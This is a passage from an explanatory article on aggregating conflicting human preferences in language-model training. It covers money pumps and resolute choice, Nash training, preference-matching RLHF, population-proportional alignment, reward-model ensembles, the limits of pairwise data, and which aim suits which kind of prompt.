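2. It can swap C for B. 65 people prefer B, so it accepts.
3. It can swap B for A by paying a small fee. 55 people prefer A, so it accepts, as long as the fee puts off no more than four of them.

The agent has paid the fee and has A again, so the trades can start over. None of the hundred people would have approved all three trades, because each has a consistent ranking. Larger majorities don't prevent cycles. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, constructs a cycle of a hundred options ranked on a hundred criteria, where each step is an improvement on 99 of the criteria.

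An agent can avoid this money pump by planning ahead. If it knows all three offers in advance, it can see that taking B in the second trade would lead it to pay for A in the third. It prefers keeping C to paying a fee for A, so it stops at C and pays nothing.

But a different order of offers can catch an agent that plans ahead. In the Upfront Money Pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent again starts with A. It can pay a small fee at once to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and stop, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards:

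- At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A.
- At the second offer the real choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B.
- At the first offer the real choice is therefore between B and A with the fee, and it pays the fee.

The agent could have kept A without paying anything by refusing every trade. An earlier money pump against agents who plan ahead assumed that they would expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider this assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The upfront version doesn't need it.

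### Drawing once and keeping the result

A chatbot that draws one response from the maximal lottery can't fall into either trap, because nobody offers it a trade. No other policy would beat the lottery on average, but once a response is drawn, a majority always prefers some other response, as it would with any single answer. On average, 59 of the hundred would vote to replace the response the model drew.

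They would have no such reason to pay for another random draw. The lottery ties with each response, so a new draw wins exactly half the votes on average against whatever the model has already shown. The money pump therefore works only when the replacement is a specific response.

Keeping the drawn response resembles what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would otherwise choose differently later. Rabinowicz argues that resoluteness protects an agent with cyclic preferences if its cycle is "benign", meaning that the whole set of options still contains a reasonable choice. One could see the maximal lottery as such a choice, although it is a distribution over responses rather than a single response.

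The standard objection is that an agent who sticks to the plan acts against its preferences. When it has to refuse C, the resolute agent still prefers C to A, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose A anyway. If the agent avoids this by changing its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up the cycle, which is the conclusion the money-pump argument was meant to support. And if the plan makes later trades impossible, the agent faces a different problem from the original.

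According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen replies that a good plan has to be defensible both when one makes it and when one carries it out. Planning can meet both conditions because it saves resources that a person values at both times. For the hundred people, the lottery is easy to defend before the draw. Afterwards, a majority would always want to replace the result, so the defense has to rely on the resources that repeated voting would use up. Rabinowicz takes the middle position that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, but that exploitability doesn't by itself prove an agent's preferences are irrational.

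This dispute applies only loosely to a chatbot that answers once. The majority preferences belong to the hundred people, not the model. The model also gets no later offers, so its situation is closest to the case where later trades are impossible.

The dispute matters more for an agent that takes many steps. Suppose a writing assistant revises a draft whenever a judge prefers the new version. If the judge has the hundred people's preferences, the assistant could go from A to C to B and back to A, using more computing power each time. A rule against returning to an earlier draft would stop the loop, but the result would then depend on the starting point. The assistant would finish with B if it started with A, with C if it started with B, and with A if it started with C.

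*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the regularised game to whole conversations with several turns. It proves that this game also has exactly one equilibrium, and that the equilibrium policy can reach the same points in a conversation as the reference policy. This extension doesn't cover an agent that consults a separate judge after every step.

### What goals a real model has

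The fixed-point equation specifies the output probabilities of an ideal policy, but not how a network produces them. One network might compare possible answers internally before choosing, while another might have learned how often to give each answer without comparing them. Both could satisfy the equation exactly. A network that gives A, B and C in the right proportions may also pursue some consistent aim when it has tools and a long task, and the equation wouldn't show this.

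No published experiment appears to test whether Nash training gives a language model less unified goals than RLHF does, or makes the model easier to exploit through trades. The nearest evidence comes from models trained in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that a model's choices can fit a single goal well. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios and found stable, measurable preferences that differed by developer. It also fine-tuned an open-weight model towards chosen levels of risk tolerance, and the model's choices matched the targets closely. Measuring a Nash-trained model in the same way could show whether one set of preferences still explains its choices when the options change. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) offered several Llama models choices between gambles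 and found some violations of transitivity, most of them in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The experiment closest to the money pump is by Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They wanted to know whether a model would keep its preferences if it examined them and could change them. For every pair of cards in each of 50 random sets of six, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have at a given point in the card game Dominion. They then looked for cycles and asked the model whether it wanted to remove each one. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them 100% of the time under all six wordings of the question.

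Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they notice them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models that are now very old, and a model that agrees to remove a cycle may not choose consistently afterwards. A cycle among Dominion cards is probably a mistake that a better player would correct, because the game has a clear objective. The hundred people's cycle comes from disagreement, so a model could remove it only by overruling a majority of at least 55 people.

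## Training for representation directly

Some developers care more about reflecting how people are divided than about giving unbeatable responses. Nash training is poorly suited to that aim. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses and 40% prefer the other, Nash training without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the majority's choice.

A model can represent people's views in several ways. Suppose a user asks whether a city should have more car-free streets. The model can cover the range of views by presenting the arguments for adding more, for adding more with exemptions, and for changing nothing. It can answer from a perspective the user names, such as that of people with limited mobility. Or it can match the share of people who hold each view, so that if half the population wants more car-free streets, half of its answers argue for them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic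 Alignment in Large Language Models*, call these aims Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively, and point out that success at one is no evidence of success at the others. Most of the methods below aim for distributional pluralism.

### Preference-matching RLHF

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy for preference collapse that changes only the penalty in RLHF. Training maximizes

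average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x), over responses y drawn from π

The average of −log π(y | x) is the policy's entropy, so the objective replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. The target is the preference-matching policy π* from earlier, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r(x, y)). Since r(x, y) is log π*(y | x) plus a constant, the objective equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ π*), so it is highest when the two policies are identical. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on a response's probability has this effect, apart from those that differ by terms that don't change the result.

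The bonus must have a weight of exactly one. On a 60–40 split, the policy then answers A 60% of the time. With half the weight it would answer A 69% of the time.

The method needs only the comparisons that RLHF already uses, and it matches the reward model's shares, which no smooth payoff in a Nash game can do. Those shares can differ from the population's. For the hundred people, the method gives A 31%, B 38% and C 31%, but 20% of them rank A first, 45% rank B first and 35% rank C first.

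Applied directly to a language model, it can produce nonsense. Nearly all possible texts are meaningless, and the entropy bonus gives each of them a little probability. If one good response scored ten points more than each of a million bad ones, it would still get only 2% of the total. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its perplexity came to about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. (A perplexity of 7 means that the model gave its tokens a typical probability of one in seven.)

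Their fix is to apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy meets a threshold, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. The guarantee then covers the shares among the responses that meet the threshold. This version produced the improvement reported earlier. With Llama-2-7B, the responses also became more than twice as long, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

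The threshold does not solve the problem of paraphrases. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the model can word B in three equally popular ways but A in only one. Each wording of B then has two thirds of A's weight, so the policy answers B 67% of the time. A developer would have to group responses by meaning before matching shares.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a fact about first choices. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other response, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate. If u(y) is the lowest win rate of response y against any other, their policy is

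π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u(z) over all responses z)

On a 60–40 split, the lowest win rates are 60% and 40%, so the policy matches the population exactly. For the hundred people, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 45% for B and 35% for C. These add up to 120%, and dividing each by that total gives 33%, 38% and 29%.

Every response is guaranteed at least a certain fraction of its share of first choices. That fraction is 1 / (sum of the u values), which a developer can compute from the comparisons. Here it is 83%, and B and C get exactly that fraction of their first-choice shares. A gets a 33% share, although only 20 people rank it first.

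A related guarantee limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. The 45 people who rank B first could raise B's probability to at most 45%, no matter how they misreported their preferences.

Like a preference-matching policy, a proportional policy cannot always give the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each u(y) by exp(β · u(y)) before dividing by the total, where β is an adjustable setting. At β = 0 the policy is proportional, and as β grows it concentrates on the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

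The experiment tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The measure of representation is the lowest ratio, across all movies, of a movie's probability under the policy to its share of first choices. RLHF and Nash training both scored zero, while the proportional policy scored 0.49. However, the proportional policy was less popular, winning 60% of the time against a movie picked at random, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash training.

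The language-model results are much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on questions about favorite colors, with ten possible answers and a simulated population. Representation was only 0.09, compared with zero for DPO, so at least one color got less than a tenth of its share. In another test, two groups of simulated users, 80% and 20% of the population, wanted different kinds of answers. The formula is exact for two options, so the score should have been 1. It was 0.50 when the groups differed on style and 0.14 when they differed on expertise, compared with 0.38 and 0.13 for DPO. GPT-4.1 had to guess which group each response was meant for, and its errors may explain part of the shortfall.

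This method also mishandles paraphrases. With three wordings of B, it answers B 67% of the time, just as preference matching does.

### Ensembles of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models instead of one. Each model has a weight and counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that favor a response equals the share of people who prefer it. Training minimizes the squared difference between this weight and this share, averaged over pairs.

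For a 60–40 split, two reward models with weights of 60% and 40% are enough. The developer fine-tunes a separate policy on each one. To match the shares, the system picks a policy at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. The same policies can serve the other aims if the system shows one answer from each policy or uses the policy that best fits what the user has asked for.

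The data must include several people's judgments of the same pair, so datasets that keep only a majority label are unsuitable. The data need not identify those people.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can reach an average squared error of ε with a number of reward models at most proportional to 1/ε, however varied the population is. They also show that removing ensemble members that represent extreme views worsens calibration by only a limited amount. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one. They train a reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust the weights each time.

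They tried this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human judges. Ensembles of two to four members often had a lower error than any single voter could achieve, and the gains leveled off at around six members. Beating a single voter is a weak test, though, because even one that gets every majority right treats a 60–40 split as 100–0, which gives it an error of 0.16 on that pair. A Bradley–Terry model that outputs 60% would have no error there. The experiments also did not fine-tune a policy on each member, so it is not yet known whether fine-tuning would preserve the shares.

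### Several responses and a choice

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) has the model draw k independent responses and lets the user pick a favorite. The aim is for a randomly drawn user to like at least one of the k responses at least as much as a single response from any rival model. The highest probability of this that a method can guarantee is k/(k+1), which is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

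Their policy is the equilibrium of a game with k+1 players. Each player submits one response, and a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. (In MNPO, the multiplayer method described earlier, a player only has to do well on average against the others.) The guarantee follows from symmetry. If all k+1 responses come from the same policy, each is equally likely to be the user's favorite, so no player wins more than 1/(k+1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy, so a rival model that takes one player's place also wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time.

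Drawing more responses from a Nash policy may not help. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the policy always returns A, so even with ten responses, 40% of people would still rather have B. If users break ties between identical responses at random, the equilibrium for two responses is 80% A and 20% B. As the number of responses k increases, the equilibrium approaches 60% A and 40% B. In the example with a hundred people, the equilibrium for two responses is 30% A, 51% B and 19% C.

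However, independent draws can waste a response by repeating an answer. With the 80–20 policy, 68% of users would see the same answer twice, and only 72% would see the answer they prefer. Showing A and B once each would satisfy everyone. Among the hundred people, two independent draws would show about 56 their favorite, while always showing B and C would do so for 80. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers can train such a policy with ordinary methods and generate the responses in parallel. In the worst case, choosing the k responses together can't guarantee more than k/(k+1) either.

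A policy trained for several responses may also do badly when the user sees only one. If it was trained for three, its guarantee falls from 75% to 25% with a single response, half of what Nash training guarantees.

Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models. They also assume that users will read all the responses and pick the right one, or that an automatic selector can pick it for them. But users may not want to read nine answers, and a selector will make mistakes.

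### What pairwise totals leave out

Populations with different first choices can have the same pairwise totals. In their 2026 survey of social choice in alignment, Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they cover use only these totals. The table compares the hundred people with another hundred who have the same win rates.

| | The original hundred | A different hundred |
|---|---|---|
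| Rankings | 20 ABC, 25 BCA, 35 CAB, 20 BAC | 40 ABC, 25 BCA, 15 CAB, 20 CBA |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 55%, 65%, 60% | 55%, 65%, 60% |
| First choices (A, B, C) | 20, 45, 35 | 40, 25, 35 |
| Maximal lottery | 50%, 33%, 17% | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| Preference matching | 31%, 38%, 31% | 31%, 38%, 31% |
| Population-proportional | 33%, 38%, 29% | 33%, 38%, 29% |
| Two-response equilibrium | 30%, 51%, 19% | 36%, 33%, 31% |

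B has the most supporters in the original population and the fewest in the other, but every method that uses only pairwise totals treats the two populations the same. Population-proportional alignment compromises between the possible populations, so it gives A a larger share than the original population would justify. A reward ensemble could reproduce the rankings in either column and be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so calibration alone doesn't determine the shares that users see.

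The two-response equilibrium does differ between the columns, but only because its game depends on how often people prefer one response to two others at once, which can't be computed from pairwise totals.

Kim and colleagues construct a sharper case, in which two populations have the same pairwise totals but a response is the favorite of a third of one and of nobody in the other. They also show that the problem grows with the number of responses. If every pair is tied, a method based on pairwise totals can't distinguish a population with evenly spread favorites from one where half the people rank a particular response first and the other half rank it last. With M responses, no such method can therefore guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share of first choices, which is 20% for ten responses.

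The solution is to collect different data, such as full rankings or each person's favorite among several responses. For opinions, surveys already record the share of people who choose each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the answers to about a thousand multiple-choice survey questions, such as what priority the US government should give to education spending. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answer shares and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13.

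Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where a hundred people each name, say, something to read besides books. After training, the average distance on new questions was still 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, and the model became worse at creative tasks. Survey shares also measure something different from preferences between responses. For example, a person who wants more education spending may still prefer a chatbot that lays out both sides.

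Even perfect shares depend on whom the developer asked, and raters are usually whoever was easy to recruit. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. They trained models either on the judgments of a representative panel alone, or on everyone's judgments, weighted by each person's chance of being selected for such a panel. They then judged the models against 75 principles written by a representative group of Americans. Training on the panel alone ranked first under all six ways of combining the results, and training on weighted judgments also beat training on unweighted ones.

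A model can also match the overall split in preferences while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one of which prefers A by 80 to 20 and the other B by the same margin. A model that adapts to the user's group but swaps the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split.

### Whether a random answer represents anyone

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and a model gives the two answers in those proportions. A randomly chosen user gets the answer they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, whereas a model that always answered A would satisfy 60% of users. Critics of random answers can fairly add that no single conversation represents the population, since each user sees only one view, chosen at random.

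The argument for sampling depends on its effect over many conversations. Someone in the minority who asks ten such questions gets about four answers they prefer, instead of none. Across all users, the minority's view keeps appearing in the model's answers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues consider sampling especially valuable for creative work such as stories and images, where a model that keeps returning to a few high-scoring responses is dull for everyone.

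The disagreement is over whether a good answer in one conversation can make up for a bad one in another. It can when people want story ideas, but someone who asks once whether to accept a medical treatment isn't helped by the answers the model gives other people. A response that explains both options would serve that person better than one option chosen at random, but it takes longer to read, and someone still has to decide which views to include and how much space to give each.

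Personalization avoids the lottery by giving each user the answer that suits them. With two answers and perfect knowledge of users' preferences, it would satisfy all hundred people. But it risks creating an echo chamber, where users stop seeing views other than their own once the model has learned them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, so that users choose among a few broad outlooks rather than each getting a model built around their own. Personalization also depends on guessing a user's views correctly, and Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often stereotype it. Both problems are easier to notice if users can see and change the perspective the model is using.

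Some questions should not get a representative answer. If one person in ten prefers a response with the wrong dose of a medicine, a model that matched preference shares would give that dose in one conversation in ten. Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. On highly contested issues, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues think a neutral answer is often safer than mirroring the population, and a refusal is sometimes necessary. They also warn that an answer that looks neutral can still frame the question in one side's favor.

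### Which aim suits which prompt

A developer could sort prompts by type and train the model towards a different aim for each type. Sorting mistakes matter most when a question of fact or safety looks like a question of taste, so doubtful cases should go in the first row.

| Kind of prompt | Aim | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, medical doses, safety | One correct answer | Check answers against evidence, not preference shares |
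| Contested political or moral questions | Cover the views | One response that sets out the main positions fairly |
| Personal advice, tone, level of detail | Follow the user | A perspective the user can see and change |
| Story ideas, names, images | Variety | Several different responses, or sampling from a calibrated ensemble |
| Simulated surveys and opinion forecasts | Match shares | Training on survey answers from a representative sample |
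| One text that a whole group must share | Broad support | A majority-based method such as Nash training |
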